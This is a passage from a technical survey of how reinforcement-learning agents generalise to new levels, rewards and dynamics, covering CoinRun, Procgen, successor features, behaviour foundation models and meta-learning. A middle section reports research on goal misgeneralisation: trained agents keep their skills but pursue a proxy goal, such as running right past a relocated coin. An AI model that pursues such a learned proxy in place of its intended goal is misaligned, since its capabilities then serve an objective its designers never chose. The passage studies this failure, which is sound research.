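Before 2018, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained on, which hid the problem. Cobbe and Klimov's group wrote CoinRun, a platform game with an almost unlimited supply of generated levels. The agent starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. The group trained agents on sets of different sizes, always for 256 million steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with random mazes in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The agents solved these percentages of levels:

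| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |

When trained on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between its success on training levels and new levels had almost disappeared. In the mazes, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 levels and fell to one point at about 64,000. The maze agents also needed memory, and the standard type they used may generalise poorly.

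Performance on new levels also depends on the network and the training method. These figures come from a fairly deep network. After training on 500 levels, it solved 80% of new CoinRun levels, while a shallower network solved 71%. The painted rectangles and a penalty on large weights also helped, but adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than either.

Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, including CoinRun, with random layouts, artwork and starting positions. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. They overfitted to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the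 set was large enough, which is unusual in machine learning. The researchers think easy levels teach skills that the agent then uses on hard ones.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as researchers then did with Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress, but when they were tested on levels in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

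The number of training levels needed depends on the game. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that about 1,000 levels close the gap between performance on training levels and unseen ones in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, while Procgen's more varied levels require over 10,000.

### States that training could never reach

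More training levels are not always available, so some recent work tries to make better use of the existing ones. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) first divides states into reachable and unreachable. A state is reachable if some policy could encounter it in the training contexts, and unreachable otherwise. For the delivery robot, a side corridor in a training building is reachable even if no delivery ever goes there, while a corridor in a new building is unreachable.

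If a test starts in a reachable state, exploring the training contexts more widely helps because the agent may already have practised there. Weltevrede and Horsch's group show that it can also help with unreachable states. In their example, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. There are four training contexts, each with its own starting end and background colour. Along the best paths, every colour goes with exactly one action, so an agent can succeed in training by learning rules such as "on this colour, go up". An agent using the standard algorithm PPO mastered all four contexts but failed on a new colour. If the agent also practises from the other three ends in each context, every colour occurs with every action, so colour no longer predicts the action. Agents trained this way did much better on the new colour.

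The practical method, Explore-Go, works in three steps:

1. At the start of each training episode, a separate exploration policy moves the agent around for a random number of steps and ignores the reward.
2. The agent treats wherever it ends up as the start of the episode and tries to solve the task from there.
3. The learning algorithm uses only the experience from the second step.

The third step matters because an exploring agent passes through many states without finding out what would have followed from acting well there. Training on that experience gives the agent wrong value estimates. In Four Rooms, a MiniGrid task with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, a rival method explored more of the environment than Explore-Go but had less accurate value estimates and generalised worse. Explore-Go also improved results on new contexts in a 3D labyrinth with first-person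 images. Most of the tasks involved reaching a location, so it is less clear how much Explore-Go would help with other tasks, such as handling objects.

### Averaging several copies of a policy

Another method starts after training has finished. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, take a trained policy, the teacher, and train several new networks to copy its actions on a set of states from the training contexts. The average of their outputs is the new policy. Each copy starts from different random weights. They agree where they have data, but in unfamiliar states their errors partly differ and so partly cancel. (In Ghosh and colleagues' ensemble, by contrast, the members trained on different levels.)

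The paper proves a bound for tasks with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that should reach for its target in the same way however someone rotates the whole scene. If the teacher is optimal in the training contexts, the copies' shortfall in the test contexts is at most

K·(κA + B/√N),

where N is the number of copies and κ measures how far a test rotation can be from the nearest training rotation. K, A and B are constants. Going from 1 copy to 100 divides the second term by 10 and leaves the first as it was, so copies can't make up for missing rotations.

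The simulated arm's results were broadly consistent with the bound. With four training rotations, the average score on new rotations was 0.78 for one copy, 0.86 for 10 and 0.98 for 100, compared with 1.17 in training. With one copy, the score was 0.39 for two training rotations and 1.11 for eight. Doubling the rotations from four to eight therefore raised the score more than increasing the copies from one to 100.

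The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and an exact symmetry, but the method still worked in Four Rooms, which has no such symmetry. The teacher, which had trained with Explore-Go, scored 0.92 on training contexts and 0.74 on new ones. On one set of states, a single copy of the teacher scored 0.72 on new contexts and an ensemble of ten scored 0.84. The ensemble beat a single copy on every set of states, and more varied states gave better copies. Gathering the Explore-Go states took only about 12% more steps in the environment than the teacher's own training.

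### The coin at the end of the level

In all these tests, the new contexts share with the training contexts whatever the generator keeps fixed. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent can therefore collect every coin either by going to the coin or by going right. Both rules earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the one the designers intended.

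In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to see which rule the agents had learned. The researchers trained agents on the usual levels, where the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and collected it only if they happened to bump into it on the way.

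Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one.

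Agents missed the coin far less often when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and more variation helped further. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post about the experiment, adamShimi noted that 2% had cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noted that capability failures became more common as more levels had a randomly placed coin, perhaps because looking for a coin is harder to learn than running right.

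Small variations in training helped less in a maze game. Langosco's agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and they still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner during training. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

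In another maze experiment, agents were trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was obviously right, because nothing in training had determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

### Did the agents have a wrong goal?

The CoinRun agents might have been going right, or they might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But its value estimates were highest just before the wall. PPO trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate values, and the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

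A standard trained agent collected the moved coin only slightly more often than a crude program that just moved and jumped to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels and the program in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the agent's skill at staying alive, and show a case where it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

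A narrower dispute concerned evidence from inside the network. jbkjr and Langosco had found that the network's value estimates mostly stopped responding to the coin once it was moved. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's creators, agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level. But he pointed out that the network they analyzed had been trained on an older version of CoinRun with slightly different graphics, so some of the change inside the network might have had nothing to do with the coin's position.

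One of Langosco's maze networks turned out to pursue both the right goal, the cheese, and the wrong one, the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82% accuracy. The policy tended to go for the cheese when it was near and for the corner otherwise. The researchers also found 11 channels in the network that track the cheese's location. By changing one number in one of these channels, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. Training had given the network a usable representation of the right goal, but the policy didn't always act on it.

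Researchers also disagree about what should count as goal misgeneralization. Langosco's definition requires goal-directed behaviour and low reward but doesn't define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further training. Otherwise they would call it a failure of capability.

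Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in what agents pursue when training leaves the goal ambiguous. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco's result with the yellow gem, so the preference seems to depend on details of the objects or the network. Agents also kept pursuing goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when those goals no longer earned any reward.

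### Making rare levels count

The 2% of unusual levels that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere, because an average can hide a rare failure, as with the policy that fails in one building in a hundred. If the cheese is rarely away from the corner in training, a policy that always runs to the corner loses so little return that training may end with that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as near-optimal when the share of levels that tell the two goals apart is no larger than training's margin of error.

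In theory, the problem disappears if training minimises the worst-case regret instead of maximising the average return. A perfect curriculum would train the corner-seeking policy only on levels where it fails, so the policy would no longer look near-optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most ε under any mixture of the same levels. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the whole level and that the curriculum always finds the worst mixture. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels.

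The experiments used three maze games, with the share of telling levels ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 10. Domain randomisation, which here means random sampling at a fixed rate, succeeded in one game when only 1% of levels were telling, but needed about 10% in the other two. In the corner game, both curricula already worked at 1%. ACCEL worked in all three games at every share above zero, but only when a program calculated the exact regret.

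In practice, a curriculum has to estimate regret, for example by comparing the agent's current return on a level with its best return there. In the third game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and the informative levels have few chests. The agent rarely did well on those levels by chance, so the estimates were misleading and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

### What nobody varied

A curriculum can't use replay to amplify a kind of level that never occurs. ACCEL could still succeed, but only when its edits could create that kind of level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, a method that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training may return an agent with the wrong goal.

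The feature that training fails to vary is often one that nobody thought of as a setting. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, the order changed randomly between episodes, but the agent's partner was always an expert that knew the order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties.

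In another of their examples, the neglected setting was episode length. An agent could collect apples for reward and shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they switched to collecting apples.

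Variation can also come from the new environment itself. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent record images, without reward, in 50 levels where the coin had been moved. Their proprietary method then produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is no longer zero-shot transfer, and someone has to notice that the original reward was ambiguous.

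All these methods depend on a person or process varying the feature that will later matter. So do robots that learn from recordings of many homes and language models that train on tasks with deliberately broken assumptions. Armstrong's standard agent trained on 100,000 different CoinRun levels but still ran past the coin, because the coin had been at the right-hand end of every level.

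## Can earlier policies be recombined or adjusted for new conditions?

The CoinRun agents had learned one policy for one reward. An agent that has learned several policies, for different goals or different kinds of building, has more options when something changes. It can combine actions from its stored policies, or it can identify the current conditions and adjust a single flexible policy to them. Some of these methods have been supported by proofs, and others have worked well on real robots. All of them require some part of the world to stay as it was in training.

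### Combining stored policies for a new reward

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose goal changes while its environment stays the same. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

A feature φ records an event that might matter, and its weight w is what that event is currently worth, so a new goal needs only new weights. Suppose the delivery robot also collects outgoing letters. Then φ₁ is 1 on a step when it delivers a parcel, φ₂ is 1 on a step when it collects a letter, and each is 0 otherwise.

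For each stored policy π, the agent learns the policy's successor features, written ψ. These are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Any standard reinforcement-learning method can learn them, with each feature standing in for the reward. The value of the action under any weights is then

Q(s, a) = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

The agent can therefore work out how good an old policy would be for a new goal without trying it. If nobody supplies the weights, the agent can estimate them from the rewards it receives, using standard regression.

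To choose an action, the agent uses a rule called generalised policy improvement. It gives each action the highest value that the action has under any stored policy, and takes the action with the highest result. Suppose the robot has a policy for parcels and a policy for letters, and that a letter is now worth half a parcel, so the weights are (1, 0.5). At a junction it can take corridor a or corridor b:

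| First action | Policy 1: parcels, letters | Value of policy 1 | Policy 2: parcels, letters | Value of policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (8, 0) | 8 | (2, 2) | 3 |
| b | (3, 2) | 4 | (0, 8) | 4 |

The best value is 8 for a and 4 for b, so the robot takes a. It would switch to b if a letter became worth more than a parcel. The robot applies the rule at every step, so it may follow the parcel policy in one corridor and the letter policy in the next.

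Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the value estimates are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them when different policies are best in different places. They also bound its loss compared with the optimal policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here γ is the discount factor, φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector, ε is the largest error in the value estimates, and ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new weights to those of stored task j. The agent should do well on a new task if it has already solved a similar one.

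The bound is loose. Suppose γ is 0.9, the estimates are exact, and the robot never delivers and collects in the same step, so φ_max is 1. If the stored policies are optimal for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the nearest is 0.5 away from (1, 0.5), and the bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The robot can't earn more than 10 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a stored policy for weights 0.1 away, the bound would be 2. A useful guarantee therefore requires a library of policies spread fairly densely over the goals that might come up.

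In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. In one experiment, an agent did 250 navigation tasks in a row, picking up objects whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and about four times that of an agent that didn't reuse any. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. But the researchers had built those eight test targets into the features, which were the distances to all 12 targets.

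### What the features leave out

Now suppose the floor of corridor a is wet, and the robot loses 10 points for crossing it. Taking a and then following policy 1 is worth about 8 − 10 = −2, so b is better. The robot still calculates 8 for a, because neither feature records wet floors.

New weights can't correct this. A step on a wet floor and a step on a dry one both have the features (0, 0) if no parcel or letter changes hands, so both earn 0·w₁ + 0·w₂ = 0 whatever the weights are. Lowering the weight on parcels below 0.5 would make the robot avoid corridor a, but it would also make the robot undervalue parcels everywhere else, including along dry routes.

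In a follow-up, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the guarantee to reward functions that the features cannot express. The loss is then at most

2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε),

where r is the true reward function, r_i is one that the features can express, r_j is the reward function of stored task j, and ‖·‖ is the largest difference on any single step. They conclude that performance should degrade gracefully as the true reward moves away from what the features can express.

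The bound is reassuring when the omission is small. If a carpet reduces the robot's reward by 0.05 points per step, omitting it adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the bound. Omitting the wet floor adds 20 × 10 = 200. With rewards between −10 and 1 per step, no policy can lose more than 110, so the bound again guarantees nothing.

A designer could add a feature for wet floors, but would have to anticipate the need for it, and the robot would have to learn the new totals for every stored policy. The 2018 paper removes some of the design work by using the reward functions of several training tasks as the features. In a 3D environment with first-person images, this gave good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately. The new reward must still be close to a weighted sum of the training tasks' rewards.

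Successor features also depend on the environment's dynamics (its transition function). If someone locks a door in corridor a, the true totals for policy 1 may fall to (0, 0), but the robot still stores (8, 0) and still takes corridor a. Changing the weights cannot correct the stored totals.

Another approach is to make the dynamics an input as well. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) trains an agent in four environments that combine two step rewards with two transition probabilities. Over a grid of other settings, its average error was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for an earlier method that trained in the same environments without representing the dynamics. In these tests, the agent received the true reward weights and transition probabilities, so the results don't show whether it could infer them.

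### One network for many rewards

Forward-backward representations (FB) remove the need for hand-picked features and a list of stored policies. They are based on the successor measure, which gives the discounted time a policy will spend in each future state. Multiplying the time in each state by the reward there and adding up the results gives the policy's value for any reward that depends on the state.

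A table with an entry for every pair of states would be far too large, so FB compresses it into two networks. The forward network F takes the current state, an action and a task vector z, which identifies a policy π_z, and outputs d numbers summarising where the agent will go. The backward network B outputs another d numbers describing any state the agent might reach. The product of the two outputs approximates the successor measure, after an adjustment for how often each state occurs in the data.

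The method works in three steps:

1. In training, which involves no task reward, the algorithm draws many task vectors. It adjusts F and B to fit the observed transitions, and trains each π_z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.
2. Later, someone specifies a task by giving a reward to each of a sample of recorded states. The agent multiplies each state's reward by its B(s), and the average of these products is the task vector.
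3. The agent runs the policy for that vector, with no further learning.

A network that serves many rewards in this way is called a behaviour foundation model. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the resulting policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. Successor features have the same condition, but here training chooses the features, and there are usually many more of them. In some of the experiments in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), B describes each state with 512 numbers. Weighted sums of these numbers can express many rewards, but they may not be able to express a penalty for one small puddle, since FB tends to keep the broad features that best predict long-term movement.

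In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the method on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained one model in simulation using 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. The same model could then imitate a dance, move into a given pose, or follow a reward such as "walk backwards with raised arms", which the researchers made by adding two simpler rewards. The robot also recovered from kicks and shoves, and got up after someone pulled it to the ground.

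To prepare the model for the real robot, Li and colleagues used domain randomisation and gave the policy a short history of what it had sensed and done. The resulting model was more robust, but it was about 2% worse at tracking motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at following rewards than an idealised version that saw the full state and trained with fixed physics. They suspect that the randomised data also made it harder to find the right task vector for a reward.

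With an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. The researchers then used trial runs to search for a better task vector, without changing the network's weights, and the robot balanced for over 15 seconds. The model could already produce the right behaviour, but the usual method of choosing a task vector had not found it because that method accounts for the task but not the load.

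### When the dynamics change

Definitions of a behaviour foundation model tend to limit it to one dynamical system. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as serving any reward function "for a given dynamical system". In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of training on data from several systems.

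In one of their examples, an agent must get through a wall to reach a goal, and the open door is in a different place in each layout. The agent sees only its own position. FB trained on one layout learns to head for the open door. FB trained on a mixture of layouts has the same problem as the offline agent with unlabelled records. It learns from an average of the layouts, which can produce a poor policy for every layout, including those in the training data.

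This is a reason to be careful with the advice to train on more environments. Bobrin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

3R/(1 − γ) · (ε_k + Δ),

where R is the largest possible reward and Δ is the error from limited data and imperfect training. The term ε_k is the error that the best pair of networks would still make on the hardest of k environments. Adding environments can reduce Δ by supplying more data, but it can never reduce ε_k. The bound also assumes that the test starts from states and actions that the training data cover.

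Their remedy, Belief-FB, adds a third network that takes a short recording of the agent moving at random in the new environment and summarises the dynamics in a vector, which goes into the forward network. Rotation-FB, a further version, also keeps the task vectors for different dynamics apart during training so that they interfere less. The table compares scores in training environments and new ones. The mazes have random walls, the walking robot faces wind from new directions, and the object-handling task has a friction of 0.4–1.0 in training and 0.1–0.3 in the test.

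| Method | Maze, training | Maze, new | Wind, training | Wind, new | Friction, training | Friction, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FB with environment labels | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The agent given a label identifying its exact training environment did best in those environments and worst in all others. A summary of how things move carries information about how a new environment resembles the old ones, which a label such as "environment 7" does not. Rotation-FB still lost over a third of its score in new mazes, but it did far better than plain FB.

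The agent also has to collect the recording. Results were poor when the recording was shorter than one full 100-step episode, and Bobrin and colleagues warn that random movement could reveal too little in more complex environments. Adding training layouts improved results quickly up to about 25 layouts, but adding more improved them by less than 3%.

### Policies that learn how to adapt

Belief-FB identifies the dynamics before acting. Meta-reinforcement learning can train a policy to do both at once. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a standard version, in which the policy is a network with a memory that receives its previous action and reward along with each observation. The training program picks a task, lets the agent play several episodes of it without clearing the memory, and adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes. It then clears the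 memory and picks another task.

An early action that earns no reward can lead to more reward later if it reveals what to do, so training can teach the agent to explore, as the game with actions A and B requires. The agent's weights stay fixed after training.

The agent is optimal if training finds the best memory-based policy and the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Neither condition is easy to verify. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) adds that many agents of this kind need thousands of interactions with a new task before they solve it reliably.

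#### Rapid motor adaptation

A walking robot has to adapt much faster than that. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot in two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, the policy receives information that a real robot would not have, such as the friction of the ground, the weight of the load and the strength of the motors. This information consists of 17 numbers, which one network compresses into a code of eight. The policy takes the code as an extra input while it learns to walk through reinforcement learning.

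The second phase trains an adaptation module to estimate the code from the robot's last half-second of movements and commands. For example, if a leg moves less than expected for the command, the robot may be carrying a load. This is supervised learning, because the simulator can supply the correct code. The robot walks using the module's estimates during this phase, so the training data also include the situations that the module's errors lead to.

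On the real robot, the policy chose an action 100 times a second and the module updated the code 10 times a second. The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a heap of dirt without failing. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail. It could also carry 12 kg, about its own weight. Its training had not included sinking ground, vegetation or steps.

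The robot could have handled mud without having learned about it, because sinking ground affects the legs somewhat as a change in friction or load does, and a code for those conditions can be good enough. Steps were harder because the robot had no vision and could react to a drop only after its foot had missed the ground. By then, half a second may be too long.

#### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes AdA, an agent trained for a much wider range of tasks. AdA plays in XLand, a simulated 3D world where a program can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks by varying the terrain, the objects, the goal and the rules for what happens when two objects touch. Some of the rules may be hidden, so the agent might have to discover, for instance, that bringing a particular pair of objects together creates the one it needs.

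AdA gets several attempts at each task and uses a large transformer as its memory. Its curriculum favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. On new tasks, including some designed by hand, it typically experimented in the first attempts, then used what it had found in later ones. It improved about as quickly as human players.

AdA shows that a policy with fixed weights can discover rules it has never encountered. The tasks still share the same controls, physics and types of rule, which is why some researchers object that meta-learning still assumes a closed world. AdA also needs to be able to retry a task, whereas the robot on the steps had only one chance, and a fall could have damaged it.

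#### Is the true context the best input?

Ndir and colleagues found that a policy doesn't always do best when it receives the real settings of its environment. They trained the network that infers the context together with the policy, so that the network keeps only what the policy can use. For a simulated four-legged robot with a varying torso mass, the total reward over training was −20,673 for an agent that received the true mass, 57,552 for one that had no information about it, and 62,282 for one that inferred a context. For a car on a steep hill, however, knowing the engine's true power led to about twice the total of inferring it. These totals come from the training environments, so they measure how well the agents learned, not how well the policies transferred.

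### Generalising from a few contexts

All these agents train on many environments. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) shows how training on just one can be enough if the agent's designers know the equations of motion.

Their method records a step in the training environment and calculates how the next state and reward would have changed if a setting, such as gravity, had been slightly different. It does this by multiplying the change in the setting by the derivative of the outcome with respect to that setting. The agent then trains on the altered step as if it had taken it in an environment with the changed setting.

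Chapman and colleagues prove that, if the equations are smooth enough and the discount factor is small enough, the error in the estimated values is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training setting. A pendulum shows how the approximation becomes less accurate farther from that setting. The acceleration that gravity gives it is proportional to 1/length. If training takes place at length 1, the approximation for length L is 2 − L. At length 1.1, this gives 0.9 instead of 0.909, an error of 1%. At length 2, it gives 0 instead of 0.5, so the agent would be practising without gravity.

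In most cases, the method did about as well in experiments as an agent that actually trained in nearby environments, and both usually beat an agent that trained in one environment without the correction. In a pendulum task with a variable goal, the method clearly beat the agent trained in nearby environments for some contexts. With a simulated ant, it did worse for some running directions.

The method requires the agent to observe the context and the designers to know the derivatives. It also fails for discontinuous changes, such as from a door that opens with a push to one that opens with a pull, because the derivative for the first door gives no information about the second.

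#### World models that take the context as an input

An agent can also learn the equations from experience. The Dreamer algorithm trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) gave the world model the context as a separate input, so that it can simulate the same situation with, say, a longer pole or stronger gravity.

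They tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with 100 training lengths. A score of 1 matches an expert trained for the conditions and 0 matches a random policy. When the agent saw the game as images, all the versions that had trained on varied lengths scored 1.00 on new lengths within the training range. Outside the range, the scores were:

| Training | Score on lengths outside the range |
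|---|---|
| One length only | 0.06 |
| Varied lengths, not given to the agent | 0.17 |
| Varied lengths, added to the observation | 0.21 |
| Varied lengths, as a separate input to the world model | 0.37 |

When the agent received the pole's angle and speed as numbers, every version scored at least 0.98 outside the range, even the one trained on a single length. The physics of a longer pole was therefore hardly a problem. The agents that worked from pictures failed because they could not determine the pole's state from an unfamiliar picture.

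The separate input didn't always help. When a simulated walking figure had both gravity and muscle strength outside the training range, and observations were given as numbers, the agent with the separate input scored 0.68, while an agent trained on the same variety of conditions without knowing the context scored 0.76.

### Keeping the model and searching for new actions

With a good world model, an agent can predict the results of several actions in a new situation and choose the best, without relying on a stored policy. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) does this for robot arms. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, proposes a movement. A world model generates a video of the likely result, and the vision-language model uses the video to correct the plan, for example by raising the gripper over the rim of a basket. The system then compares a few similar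 movements in the same way and carries out the best.

The planner can also include earlier policies in its plans. In one test, the researchers trained a grasping policy on five demonstrations per task. It failed when they moved the objects, but it could still grasp an object from close by. The planner moved the arm to a position from which the imagined grasp succeeded, and then ran the policy.

With the objects in new places, the planner completed 82.0% of the tasks and π₀.₅ completed 1.7%. π₀.₅ is a vision-language-action model, a large pre-trained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. It often reached for the place where the object had been in training. Without the world model's imagined videos, the planner completed 37.7%. On two new tasks with a real arm, the full planner succeeded 65% of the time, the planner without the videos 10%, and π₀.₅ 0%. The researchers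 had first updated the world model for those tasks with ten failed attempts on the robot, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that planning can outperform imitation when many tasks share the same dynamics. Suppose there are 100 tasks and 10,000 training episodes. An imitator gets about 100 demonstrations of each task, which may not help with the others. A planner can use all 10,000 episodes to learn the dynamics, which apply to every task. The upper bound on its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K episodes, however many tasks there are. The advantage appears only when the number of tasks is large. The result also assumes that the planner can recognise success on a new task, which is the vision-language model's job here.

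### What each method holds fixed

| Method | What must stay the same | What may change | Novelty that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | Dynamics and reward features | Weights on the features | A locked door, or a hazard that no feature records |
| Forward-backward representations | Dynamics and learned features | Any reward the features can express | A heavy load or a new layout |
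| Belief-FB and Rotation-FB | The general kind of variation in the dynamics | Rewards, and dynamics similar to those in training | Dynamics that a short random walk doesn't reveal |
| Meta-reinforcement learning, including AdA | The family of tasks and the controls | Goals and rules within the family | A type of rule that the family lacks |
| Rapid motor adaptation | The goal of walking, and the ways in which conditions affect the legs | Ground and load | A change that the robot feels too late |
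| Derivatives and contextual world models | The list of settings and, for derivatives, smooth equations | The values of the settings | An unlisted setting, a sudden jump, or an unfamiliar image |
| Planning with a world model | Dynamics and the ability to recognise success | Goals and positions of objects | An object that behaves in a way the model doesn't predict |

If the delivery robot's recipient moves to another desk, successor features or FB can handle the change, provided that the features distinguish the two desks and someone tells the robot about the new one. Rapid motor adaptation would not help, because the robot's movement has not changed.

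If a door is rehung to open the other way, new reward weights don't help, but an agent that infers its current conditions can cope if it trained on doors that opened each way. In a new wing, an agent could use a policy or a world model that has learned how corridors generally work, although it may have to explore first.

A door with a badge reader is harder for all of these methods if nothing like it occurred in training. Successor features have no entry for badges, and a meta-trained agent has not been trained to look for one. The planner may do best, since its vision-language model might recognise the reader from general knowledge. But its world model would also have to predict that the door opens after the robot holds up a badge. If its training included nothing like that, someone will have to extend or retrain the model.

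## Does an open world defeat any policy trained in advance?

The badge reader was hard for every method of reusing policies because nothing like it had occurred in training. Developers can add badge readers to the simulator, but buildings will keep acquiring things that no developer thought of. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning leaves agents unprepared for such things and that more training of the usual kind may not fix this. They think that nobody can put a probability on certain future events, that the field's mathematics leaves these events out, and that there is no reason to expect a neural network to respond well to them. Training an agent to adapt doesn't solve the problem either, because a researcher still chooses what the agent practises adapting to.

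### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where someone can measure the probabilities, from "uncertainty", where nobody can. The latter is now called Knightian uncertainty, and Lehman and colleagues equate it roughly with "unknown unknowns". For the delivery robot, the share of doors that open with a pull falls under risk, because a developer can count doors, while a kind of door that nobody has invented yet falls under Knightian uncertainty.

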